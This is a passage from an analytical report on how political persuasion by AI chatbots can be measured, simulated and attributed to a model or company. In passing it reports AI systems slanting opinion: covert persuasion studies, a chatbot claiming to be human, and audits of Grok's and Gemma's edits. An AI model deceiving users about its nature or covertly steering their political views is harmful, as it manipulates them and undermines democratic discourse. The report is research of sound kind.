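The formula makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that effects fade at a constant rate. A loss of 60% a month would leave almost nothing after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found about 15% of the AI's effect remaining after a median of ten months in their 2026 trials. A small part of the effect seems to last much longer than the rest, so effects would build up more than the formula predicts.

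The other assumption is that the tenth conversation persuades as much as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate, and they set out to examine that belief. It may not hold for chatbots, because someone who has heard an argument nine times has probably already changed their mind or decided not to. In Kalla's study, eight weeks of covert persuasion had only a small total effect. This is evidence against rapid accumulation if the policy came up often, but not if most participants never mentioned it.

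### What it costs to reach a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost of persuading voters. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and can then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

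The team ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the first had 5,150 participants and concerned cheaper state-college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented itself as either an AI or a human. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college aid and other benefits, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot was as persuasive when it claimed to be human as when it presented itself as an AI.

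The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues: tuition, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot again did no better than the advertisements, and on the full five-point scale it did worse by 0.06 points.

With acceptance roughly equal, the comparison depended on how much it cost to get each message to people. In the first experiment, about 5 percentage points of extra support for the tuition policy remained after five weeks. The researchers assumed that an advertisement outside a survey would have only 1% of that effect, because viewers would pay less attention, and that a chatbot would keep all of it. They tried three ways of recruiting people for conversations: advertisements on Meta's platforms, Meta advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation, and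 the survey platform Prolific.

| Route | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

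The headline result, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots against $100 for ordinary campaigning, depends heavily on discounting survey effects for campaigning but not for chatbots. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect persists outside the survey, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, partly because field studies of campaign persuasion often find minimal effects. If 14% applied to both, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots roughly $340 to $530.

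That second adjustment may reduce the effect too much, since a person who has clicked on an invitation and started typing is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But keeping the whole effect would overstate it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, as they found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Their estimates do not establish that chatbots were the cheaper option.

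The evidence on reach is firmer because it comes from a direct count. The paid Meta advertisement appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes if 1% of them talked to the chatbot, or about 290,000 if 14% did.

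The chatbot invitation yielded about 0.04 points per person shown the message, close to the advertisement's 0.05. So few people replied to the invitation that the chatbot's average effect shrank a hundredfold, which removed nearly all of its advantage in persuasion.

### What later models change

Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments gave a higher estimate for the acceptance step. Newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 in the 2025 study, and clearly beat campaign advertisements. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–74 to about $31–47. Better models may not account for the whole increase, because the chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words in a typical conversation and the researchers gave them different instructions.

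A more persuasive model has no effect on people who never open the conversation. In the midterm texting campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, which is the same order of magnitude as the response on Meta. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises researchers for focusing on the effect per person and neglecting how many people see the content. The numbers here support this criticism. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the most persuasive model had about 1.2 times the effect of the least persuasive one on tuition, and about 1.4 times on the minimum wage. By comparison, the share of adults who use AI to look up election information is about 24 times the share who accepted a paid invitation on Meta.

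Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the low apparent impact of AI persuasion in the world than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention, so low reach counts as low ability. A regulator has reason to assess reach and convincingness separately. A larger audience is much more concerning if a chatbot has little impact because few people listen to it than if it has little impact because it is unconvincing.

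The limit on reach also applies mainly to campaigns, foreign governments and others who have to buy attention. The rent chatbot's provider already has 20 million users and pays nothing extra to favor one argument over another. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive models could sway public contests by choosing which positions the models will argue for. A provider's influence is instead limited by how often users bring up politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. If so, a provider's influence on most policy questions will stay small, except in the last days before a vote, when many people have the same question at once.

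### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

An estimate from the chain is only as good as the effect that goes into it, and small effects need very large trials. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each. Chance makes the difference between their averages vary with a standard error of SD × √(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that large, the trial would succeed only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With d for the effect in SDs,

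d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

If answers collected beforehand explain 75% of the variance in the later ones, a quarter of the people will do.

| True effect | People per group | With earlier answers that explain 75% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (Kalla's open conversation) | 121 | 30 |
| 0.034 SD (Kalla's covert persuasion) | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 39,000 |

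If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.12 SD, or 0.06 SD if participants' earlier answers predicted their later ones well. Either way, it would miss a true effect of 0.034 SD more than half the time.

A study needs a much larger sample when few people in each group are exposed to the slant. Suppose the rent chatbot moves the people who ask about the cap by 0.04 SD, which is one point on the 0–100 scale, but only one user in ten asks. The average effect over all users is then 0.004 SD. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, so the sample rises from 9,800 per group to about 980,000.

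The company could avoid this by assigning each user to a version when they first ask about rents, rather than assigning every user in advance. Both groups would then contain only people who asked, and 9,800 in each would be enough. An outside researcher can't do this without the company's help, because only the company knows when a user asks.

National polls are no substitute. The SD on a yes-or-no question is at most 50 points, so the low American estimate of 0.2 points is again about 0.004 SD. To detect that change, a poll before the election and another after it would need 980,000 respondents each. The high estimate of 4.4 points would need only about 2,000 each, and pollsters would probably notice such a shift, though they could not say what caused it. Ordinary polls can therefore make very large effects of a single slant look unlikely when opinion has barely moved.

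### The advertiser's version of the problem

Advertisers face the same problem when they measure small effects on spending. Suppose a shop spends 10 pence per customer on an advertisement and keeps half of whatever customers spend as profit. The advertisement breaks even if it raises average spending by 20 pence. Most customers buy nothing in a given month and a few buy a great deal, so the standard deviation (SD) of spending might be £50. The break-even effect is then 0.004 SD, and the shop needs 980,000 customers in each group to tell an advertisement that breaks even from one that does nothing. To tell a 10% return from breaking even, it has to detect a difference of 2 pence, which takes 98 million customers per group.

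Sales figures may not show whether an advertisement was worth the money. The effects of political advertising are also very uncertain. When Chen and colleagues asked experts how much of an effect measured in a survey persists outside the survey, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

The shop's tills record what every customer spends, but a regulator has no such record of people's opinions and has to survey them. If one user in twenty answers, researchers would have to invite more than six million people to get 157,000 in each group of a trial, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The regulator's job is easier than the shop's if only large shifts matter, because the trial need only rule those out, whereas the shop has to know whether the effect exceeds 20 pence.

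### When people influence each other

The calculation so far includes only a chatbot's effects on the people who use it. But a tenant who reads there that rent caps discourage housebuilding may repeat it to a neighbour who has never used the chatbot. An effect on people who were not exposed directly is called a spillover. Spillovers can be substantial. In a 2010 Facebook experiment, a message encouraging people to vote affected both its recipients and their friends.

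Spillovers add to the national total, and they also distort the experiments used to estimate the individual effect. Suppose half the adults in a town use the slanted chatbot and the other half use a balanced one. The slanted chatbot lowers its users' ratings of the cap by 1 point. Those users talk to their neighbours in the other group, whose ratings fall by 0.4 points. The researchers compare the groups and find a difference of 0.6 points. Since half the town used the slanted chatbot, they conclude that it lowered the town's average by 0.3 points, when the average actually fell by 0.7.

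The researchers can also overestimate the effect. If the neighbours find the arguments irritating and become 0.4 points keener on the cap, the difference between the groups is 1.4 points. The researchers would infer that the town's average fell by 0.7 points, when it actually fell by only 0.3. A trial that randomises individuals can't distinguish these cases, and a larger sample doesn't help, because the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the slant.

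Researchers can deal with this by randomising whole communities. Everyone in some towns gets the slanted version and everyone in the others gets the balanced one, so the measured effect includes the influence of conversations between neighbours. Researchers can also vary the share of users who get the slanted version, say none in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. They can then measure the spillover alone by comparing users who got the balanced version in the half-and-half towns with users in the towns where everyone got it.

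This costs precision, because people in the same town resemble each other. They read the same local paper and pay similar rents, so the hundredth person surveyed there adds less information than the first. If researchers survey m people in each town, and a fraction ρ of the variation in opinion lies between towns, they need

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many people as in a trial of individuals. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and they survey 100 people per town. The multiplier is about 3, and detecting 0.034 SD takes about 40,500 people in 405 towns per group instead of 13,600 individuals. Surveying 1,000 people in each town reduces the number of towns only to 285, and no number of people per town can bring it below 272. Surveying the towns beforehand would help, as it does with individuals. Even so, a country needs a great many towns for such a trial, and the provider has to be able to tell which one each user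 lives in.

Some of the slant's influence also reaches the comparison towns, because people argue about rents with relatives elsewhere and with strangers online. Less of it spreads between larger units such as regions, but there are fewer regions, and a trial with ten on each side could detect only a very large effect. Some consequences reach everyone, whatever the size of the unit. For example, if the governing party sees support for the cap slipping in the exposed towns and drops the policy, the comparison towns lose it too.

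Measurement is hardest when no unexposed group is left. Suppose almost everyone uses a chatbot with the same slant, and the few non-users hear its arguments from friends, newspapers and politicians who use it. National support for the cap falls by 3 points among users and non-users alike, so comparing the two groups would show no effect. A researcher could still give some users a balanced version, but they would go on living among people who had absorbed the slant. The trial would show only the effect of switching one person's chatbot, not what opinion would be if the slant had never existed.

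Researchers could compare the population with its own past, or with a country where the chatbot is less popular, though both differ in many other ways. A provider could also create a comparison group by introducing a major change region by region, in random order, so that some regions remain unexposed for a few months. A regulator could require this, but only before the change has reached everyone. After that, researchers would have to model how opinions spread from person to person, and their estimate would depend on what they assume about how people influence each other.

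## Can simulation supply what experiments cannot?

When no unexposed group is left to study, researchers can model how people influence each other and calculate what opinion would be with and without the slant. Some of these models are a line of algebra, and others use language models to simulate the citizens.

### A formula for social influence

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published one of the best-known models in 1990. Each person has a starting view, and in every round of discussion they mix it with the opinions of others:

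new opinion = (1 − a) × starting view + a × average opinion of the people they listen to.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to others. Suppose a tenant starts by rating the rent cap at 60, gives others half the weight, and hears an average rating of 40. She moves to 50. In the next round her neighbours hear 50 instead of 60, so their ratings change too, and this continues until opinions settle.

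Now suppose the neighbours discuss the cap online with an AI tool that polishes their posts. It makes each post read d points less favourable to the cap than its writer intended. If everyone has the same a, everyone's rating eventually falls by the same amount, s. Each person gives weight a to posts that carry both the fall so far and the tool's slant, so s = a(s + d), which gives

s = a·d / (1 − a).

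With a slant of one point and a = 0.5, ratings are down 0.5 points after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and they settle at 1 point down.

| Weight given to others (a) | Fall after one round | Fall after ten rounds | Long-run fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 1 point |
| 0.8 | 0.8 points | 3.6 points | 4 points |
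| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 5.9 points | 9 points |

The long-run fall depends only on the slant and *a*. Researchers can estimate the slant by comparing posts before and after editing, but they seldom measure *a*, and small errors in it greatly change the estimated fall. If *a* is estimated at 0.8, give or take 0.05, the long-run fall could be anywhere from 3 to 5.7 points.

Experiments have supported the model in small and medium-sized groups, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017). But people who meet to discuss a question may give each other more weight than they give strangers online. Estimating *a* for a whole population is harder because researchers often have only yes-or-no answers instead of exact numbers for people's opinions. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*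 (2026) tries to work around this problem. An example in *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, draws the weights at random. The formula also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so ten rounds could mean a week or a year.

The slant grows only because the tool adds it to every message in every round. The rent chatbot, by contrast, advises people in private. If it lowers everyone's starting view by d and doesn't alter their messages, then s = (1 − a)·d + a·s, so s = d for any value of a. Conversation spreads the change without enlarging it. The model therefore gives no reason to multiply the earlier estimates for the rent chatbot, unless people start pasting its answers into their posts.

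### AI that edits what people say to each other

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) applied the Friedkin–Johnsen model to real tools of this kind. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI feature for improving posts, and X has a button that prompts the chatbot Grok to explain a post.

The researchers first measured slant by having nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the slant was the edited post's score minus the original's. Models from all five families they tested introduced slants, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. In one set of posts, Google's Gemma 3 shifted the text towards "in favour" on five of six topics.

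A model's stated opinions did not reliably predict these slants. The correlation was only 0.41, and on atheism the models' statements were favourable while their edits tended to make posts less favourable. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements with human readers because the scoring software may make mistakes.

In their version of the model, the tool pulls each post part of the way towards a fixed position. The pull weakens as public opinion approaches that position, which limits the growth. If the tool keeps a share m of the writer's opinion, the long-run shift is a / (1 − a·m) times the average slant it would introduce into people's starting opinions. With a = 0.8 and a tool that moves each post a tenth of the way (m = 0.9), the multiplier is 2.9 instead of 4.

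The researchers then simulated discussion on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links, using the slants they had measured for Gemma 3. When 60% of users let the tool edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off slant.

The network was real, but the researchers chose the users' starting opinions and how much weight users gave to other people's opinions. The multiplier of 8.9 is the highest among the combinations the researchers tried. In the simple formula, a multiplier that large requires people to give others about 90% of the weight. It can still produce a small shift, since 8.9 times a slant of a tenth of a point is less than one point.

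Their audit of Grok did not depend on *a*. Using X's published instructions for the feature, they had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, which produced 1,170 claims. The claims supported the post's stance 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life (95% interval 9 to 38). When they removed a guideline telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", they could no longer detect a difference. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, but the audit is good evidence that one design choice slanted the text.

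Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform to find out how such slants affect people's opinions across a network.

### Language models in place of citizens

The Friedkin–Johnsen model reduces each person to a number, so it can't represent what anyone says. Agent-based models add more detail by simulating many individuals, called agents, who follow rules and react to each other. Social scientists have used them since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled segregation. Critics complained that the rules were crude and that modellers had often made them up. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced the rules with language models. Each agent typically has a written description and a memory of earlier events, and a language model generates what the agent says or does next.

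*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) studies how a stubborn minority affects the rest of a group of 50 agents, all run by the small model Llama 3.2. The agents rated a policy from −2 to +2, explained their ratings, read everyone else's, and could then move by one step. Up to 10 biased agents stayed fixed at +2, while the rest started between −1 and +1. After ten rounds with 10 biased agents, the others had moved up by 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on the topic. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change, with its parameter *a* set at 0.5, gave a shift of only 0.5 points.

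Berjawi and colleagues take this as a sign that language makes a minority more influential than classical models suggest. But on three of the four topics, the agents moved up by 0.7 to 0.8 points even without biased agents, so Llama's own leanings caused much of the movement. The comparison also depends on the choice of a. If neutral agents start at an average of 0 and a is 0.9, the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts a shift of about 1.3 points, which closes most of the gap.

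The researchers also measured how closely the other agents' explanations resembled those of the biased agents. The resemblance rose steadily with the number of biased agents, and it grew substantially even in settings where ratings moved only moderately. Someone who read only the explanations would therefore have overestimated how much the agents agreed.

If people behave in the same way, the more partisan wording that Wang and colleagues found on Reddit may overstate how far opinions moved. The simulation is a reason to check for this, but it had no human participants, so it can't show that people behave this way. It also compared wording only in the final round, which leaves open whether people who adopt a group's vocabulary later adopt its opinions.

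### How closely do the agents match real people?

A simulation of polarization needs agents that disagree about as much as real people do. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested this on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. GPT-4o-mini played a member of each of 20 demographic groups, 20 times per question. Its answers were far too uniform, with a standard deviation 0.42 below that of the real answers on average.

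Asking the model to predict the whole group's answers at once worked much better. The standard deviation was only 0.04 too high, and the predicted distribution was closer to the real one in 77% of cases. But this doesn't help simulate conversations between people, which requires modeling each person individually.

Richer descriptions of the people being simulated may help. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that gave a model transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 Americans. The resulting agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

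A model that matches people's opinions may not match how they change their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, in which only one reply had changed the original poster's mind. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5, to play the poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material. Predicting whether one stranger will change their mind is hard for humans too, so these results don't rule out better predictions of averages across many people.

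Language models appear to predict average effects well in some tests. Anthis and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Hewitt and others, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects across 70 US experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was more reliable than human experts in many cases. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached 78% accuracy on the results of 276 field experiments in economics. However, predictions were less reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, and many political questions involve all three.

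A model can predict which treatments work best and still get the size of every effect wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested predictions of effect size against an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that paid for tree planting, all on 100-point scales.

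| Method | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Simple statistical models fitted to human data | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted people's answers almost as well as the statistical models, but their errors in estimating treatment effects were twice as large. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (correlation of 0.10). Choosing the prompt that best reproduced people's answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Even with the best prompt for treatment effects, the average error was over five points, several times the one-point effect in the rent example.

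The tree-planting task accounted for much of the error, so predictions about opinions alone would be more accurate. The models were also small and older (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and stronger ones may do better. But Li and Ji's main warning would still apply. Researchers can't tell whether simulated effects are right by checking only that the simulated answers look right.

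### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations and found that many researchers validated them by having someone judge whether the behaviour was believable. They argue for "operational validity" instead, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. By that standard, a simulation could be accurate enough to illustrate how a rumour spreads but not to estimate how many people believe it.

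Believable text is weak evidence that a simulation models influence accurately. In *The Collective Turing Test* by Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), people comparing a real Reddit thread with an AI-written one mistook the AI thread for the real one 39% of the time. The text was fairly convincing, but the models that wrote it may still respond to arguments differently from people. Larooij and Törnberg describe one simulation that reproduced herd behaviour on Reddit, but its agents followed the herd more than humans do.

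A simulation can also match the average of human data but not its spread. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 studies, found that most checked whether the average matched and fewer checked the spread. The studies that checked the spread usually found less variety in the simulations than in the human data.

Results may also depend on details unrelated to society. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They wrote the same description of a player either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The effect of layout was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly half as large with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about one point with DeepSeek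 V3.2. Other choices, such as how the researchers presented the history of the game, made little difference. A researcher can't tell which details matter without testing them on several models.

Anthis and colleagues defend simulation, arguing that its main problems are solvable. For example, chatbots trained to be agreeable may imitate stubborn people poorly, but researchers can ask a model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a role. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms.

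Others point out that every method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, including surveys of real people. Ye and colleagues agree, but note that other fields have developed standard checks for this. They propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim, with only modest checks for exploring an idea, more for explaining why a society polarizes, and the most for predicting the effect of a policy. Even a simulation that passes these checks may be weaker evidence than a study of real people.

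This seems a sensible compromise, though researchers have been slow to adopt such checks. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) came closer than most in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared it with a real one. The simulation reproduced some familiar patterns of online behaviour but differed systematically from the real forum on others. Meanwhile, *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 already returned 4,200 results for that year.

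### What a regulator could do with a simulated estimate

Simulation is most useful for comparing mechanisms. The Friedkin–Johnsen model shows why a tool that slants every message could matter more than a chatbot that gives the same slant in private. This comparison holds for any value of a above 0.5, so a regulator who doesn't know a exactly could still use it to decide which product to investigate first.

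Simulation can also help researchers plan experiments. Suppose a platform randomly assigns whole towns to a slanted or a balanced editing tool. In the model, ratings fall by a·d in the first round and by a·d / (1 − a) in the long run, so dividing the first fall by the second gives 1 − a. If ratings fall by 0.8 points at first and eventually by 4, a is 0.8. Researchers would therefore need to survey people early as well as late, and often enough to tell how long a round lasts. Agents could help them choose which arguments to test, since models are better at ranking effects than at estimating their size.

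Simulation can also put bounds on the size of a harm. Suppose a law forbids any slant that lowers national support for a policy by more than two points, and the editing tool's slant is one point but it edits only one post in twenty. If those posts are spread evenly, the average slant per post is 0.05 points. Even at a = 0.9, support falls by 0.45 points in the long run, and a would have to be about 0.98 for the fall to exceed two points. A regulator could reasonably drop such a case, provided it thought the model captured the main ways that opinions spread.

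A penalty is harder to justify, because a regulator and a company could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company broke the law. If the tool edited every post, a regulator who set *a* at 0.8 would estimate a fall of 4 points, and a company that set it at 0.5 would estimate a fall of 1. Replacing the formula with agents would put the disputed number inside a language model, where it is harder to examine. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that people may treat agent simulations as causal or policy-relevant models when researchers have tested only whether the text is plausible.

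Some policy simulations don't attempt to measure effects. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write stories about harms from AI, then rewrite them as if the EU AI Act's transparency rules applied. They asked 234 people to rate the stories. The ratings show how effective readers expected the rules to be. They may be useful for brainstorming, but a regulator could not base a fine on them.

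The best argument for penalising companies on simulated evidence is that nothing else may be available once everyone has been exposed. A company could also benefit from refusing to run the experiment that would settle the matter. A regulator could instead use the simulation to justify ordering data or a trial, and fine a company for refusing, which is easy to prove. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who produced the multiplier of 8.9, don't treat it as proof of harm either. They write that further research has to establish a causal link between slanted edits and civic discourse or voting, and that it is unclear whether judges would count such edits as a systemic risk under EU law.

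## Can a change in society be attributed to one model or company?

Attribution means assigning a share of an observed change to a particular cause, model or company. Suppose national support for the rent cap falls by three percentage points in a year, and a regulator suspects the rent chatbot. The regulator has to choose what to compare the chatbot with and allow for everything else that affected support that year. A court hearing one tenant's claim would also have to link the chatbot to that tenant's opinion.

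### The choice of comparison

The size of a treatment effect depends on which alternative researchers compare the treatment with. Suppose people give the cap an average rating of 54 after asking the rent chatbot about it. The table gives invented ratings for the same people under four alternatives.

| Alternative | Average rating | Effect of the current chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced version of the same chatbot | 55 | −1 point |
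| Last year's version, which had a stronger slant | 53 | +1 point |
| A rival's chatbot with the same slant | 54 | None |
| No chatbots, so people read landlords' websites | 51 | +3 points |

If the harm is lost support, the same product is harmful in the first row, harmless in the third and beneficial in the other two. Banning only this chatbot would probably lead to the situation in the third row, because its users would switch to a rival.

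AI developers face the same choice when they assess "marginal risk", the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models as a possible baseline. With that baseline, a company may relax its safeguards if a similar model with weaker ones is already available. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

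Using last year's model as the baseline allows small changes to build up. Suppose each annual version lowers support by half a point more than the one before, and the law forbids an increase of more than one point. Every version would be legal, but after six years the increase would total three points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes basing the release of an openly available model on a comparison with the previous one.

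Comparing against a world without chatbots avoids this problem, but that world becomes harder to estimate each year because newspapers and campaigns have adapted to chatbots too. The comparison also mixes one company's effect with the whole industry's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours limits on the increase in risk that AI causes, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own current systems or only its competitors'. If the baseline included systems that competitors were expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

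For the rent chatbot, a balanced version seems the best comparison because it isolates the slant and the company could have released it. It can't show whether the country is better off with chatbots, which the last row of the table covers. The regulator should choose the baseline before seeing any results, or it could pick whichever one gives the answer it wants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before the analysis.

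Courts have sometimes relied on policy grounds to choose which hypothetical world to compare with the real one. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes lawsuits in which governments sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. A possible defence was that smokers die earlier and so cost health services less. Courts usually refused to hear this defence, and compared the real world with one in which people lived just as long but smoked less and were healthier.

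### Other causes of the same change

In a country of 50 million adults, a three-point fall means 1.5 million fewer supporters. The earlier calculations suggested that the rent chatbot's slant reduced the cap's support by about 4,000 people, or 20,000 if one asker in a hundred changed sides. That is between 0.3% and 1.3% of the fall. Even if conversations between neighbours tripled the higher figure, the chatbot would account for only 4%. A rough estimate can therefore rule out one product as the main cause, although it can't identify the main cause.

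Other chatbots, social media, party campaigns, landlords' advertising and events such as the bankruptcy of a large housebuilder may also have contributed. These causes affect each other. For example, a burst of advertising may prompt more people to ask a chatbot about the cap. Chatbot use would then rise as support for the cap fell, even if the chatbot persuaded nobody.

When two causes strengthen each other, there is no natural way to divide their combined effect between them. Suppose advertising alone or chatbots alone would lower support by one point, but together they lower it by three. This could happen because people ask a chatbot about an advertisement's claim and take the answer as confirmation. Removing either cause would make the fall two points smaller, so attributing two points to each would account for four points of a three-point fall. A court could give each cause half the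 blame, but it would be choosing that split by convention rather than measuring it.

Suppose two companies' chatbots make the same argument, and hearing it once is enough to persuade people who use both. These people would still be persuaded if either chatbot were removed, but not if both were. Lawyers commonly ask whether the damage would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. Under that test, each company could avoid liability by arguing that the other's chatbot would have persuaded the same people anyway.

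Users who repost answers make attribution harder still. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a neighbourhood group may influence hundreds of people who have never used the chatbot, but the provider records only one conversation. The user chooses the passage and may rewrite it, and the platform's algorithm influences who sees it. A rival chatbot may then find the post online and repeat it. Researchers could search for exact copies, but they could not trace an argument that people retell in their own words.

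### General and specific causation

Courts distinguish between showing that a product can cause a harm and showing that it did so in a particular case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives the example of a lawsuit against Pfizer, in which more than 3,000 women claimed that its cholesterol drug, Lipitor, had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to prove general causation (that Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (that it caused theirs).

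Pfizer won. The court found that the women had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, though it was willing to consider general causation for 80. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it found that the women could not establish specific causation.

Both parts of the ruling matter for chatbots. Most of the evidence that chatbots change political opinions comes from models instructed to persuade. This resembles the evidence about the 80-milligram dose, and it does not establish that a mild, accidental slant has the same kind of effect. Even a perfect experiment on the slant itself would establish only general causation, and a tenant who sued would still have to show that the chatbot had changed her own mind.

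### The probability that a chatbot caused someone's view

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg define the probability of causation as the chance that a person who was exposed, and who had the outcome, would not have had it without the exposure. For the rent chatbot, this is the chance that someone who used it and now opposes the cap would otherwise not have opposed it. If p₀ is the share of people who would hold the view without exposure and p₁ the share who hold it with exposure, then

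1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁,

with the lower bound never below 0 and the upper bound never above 1.

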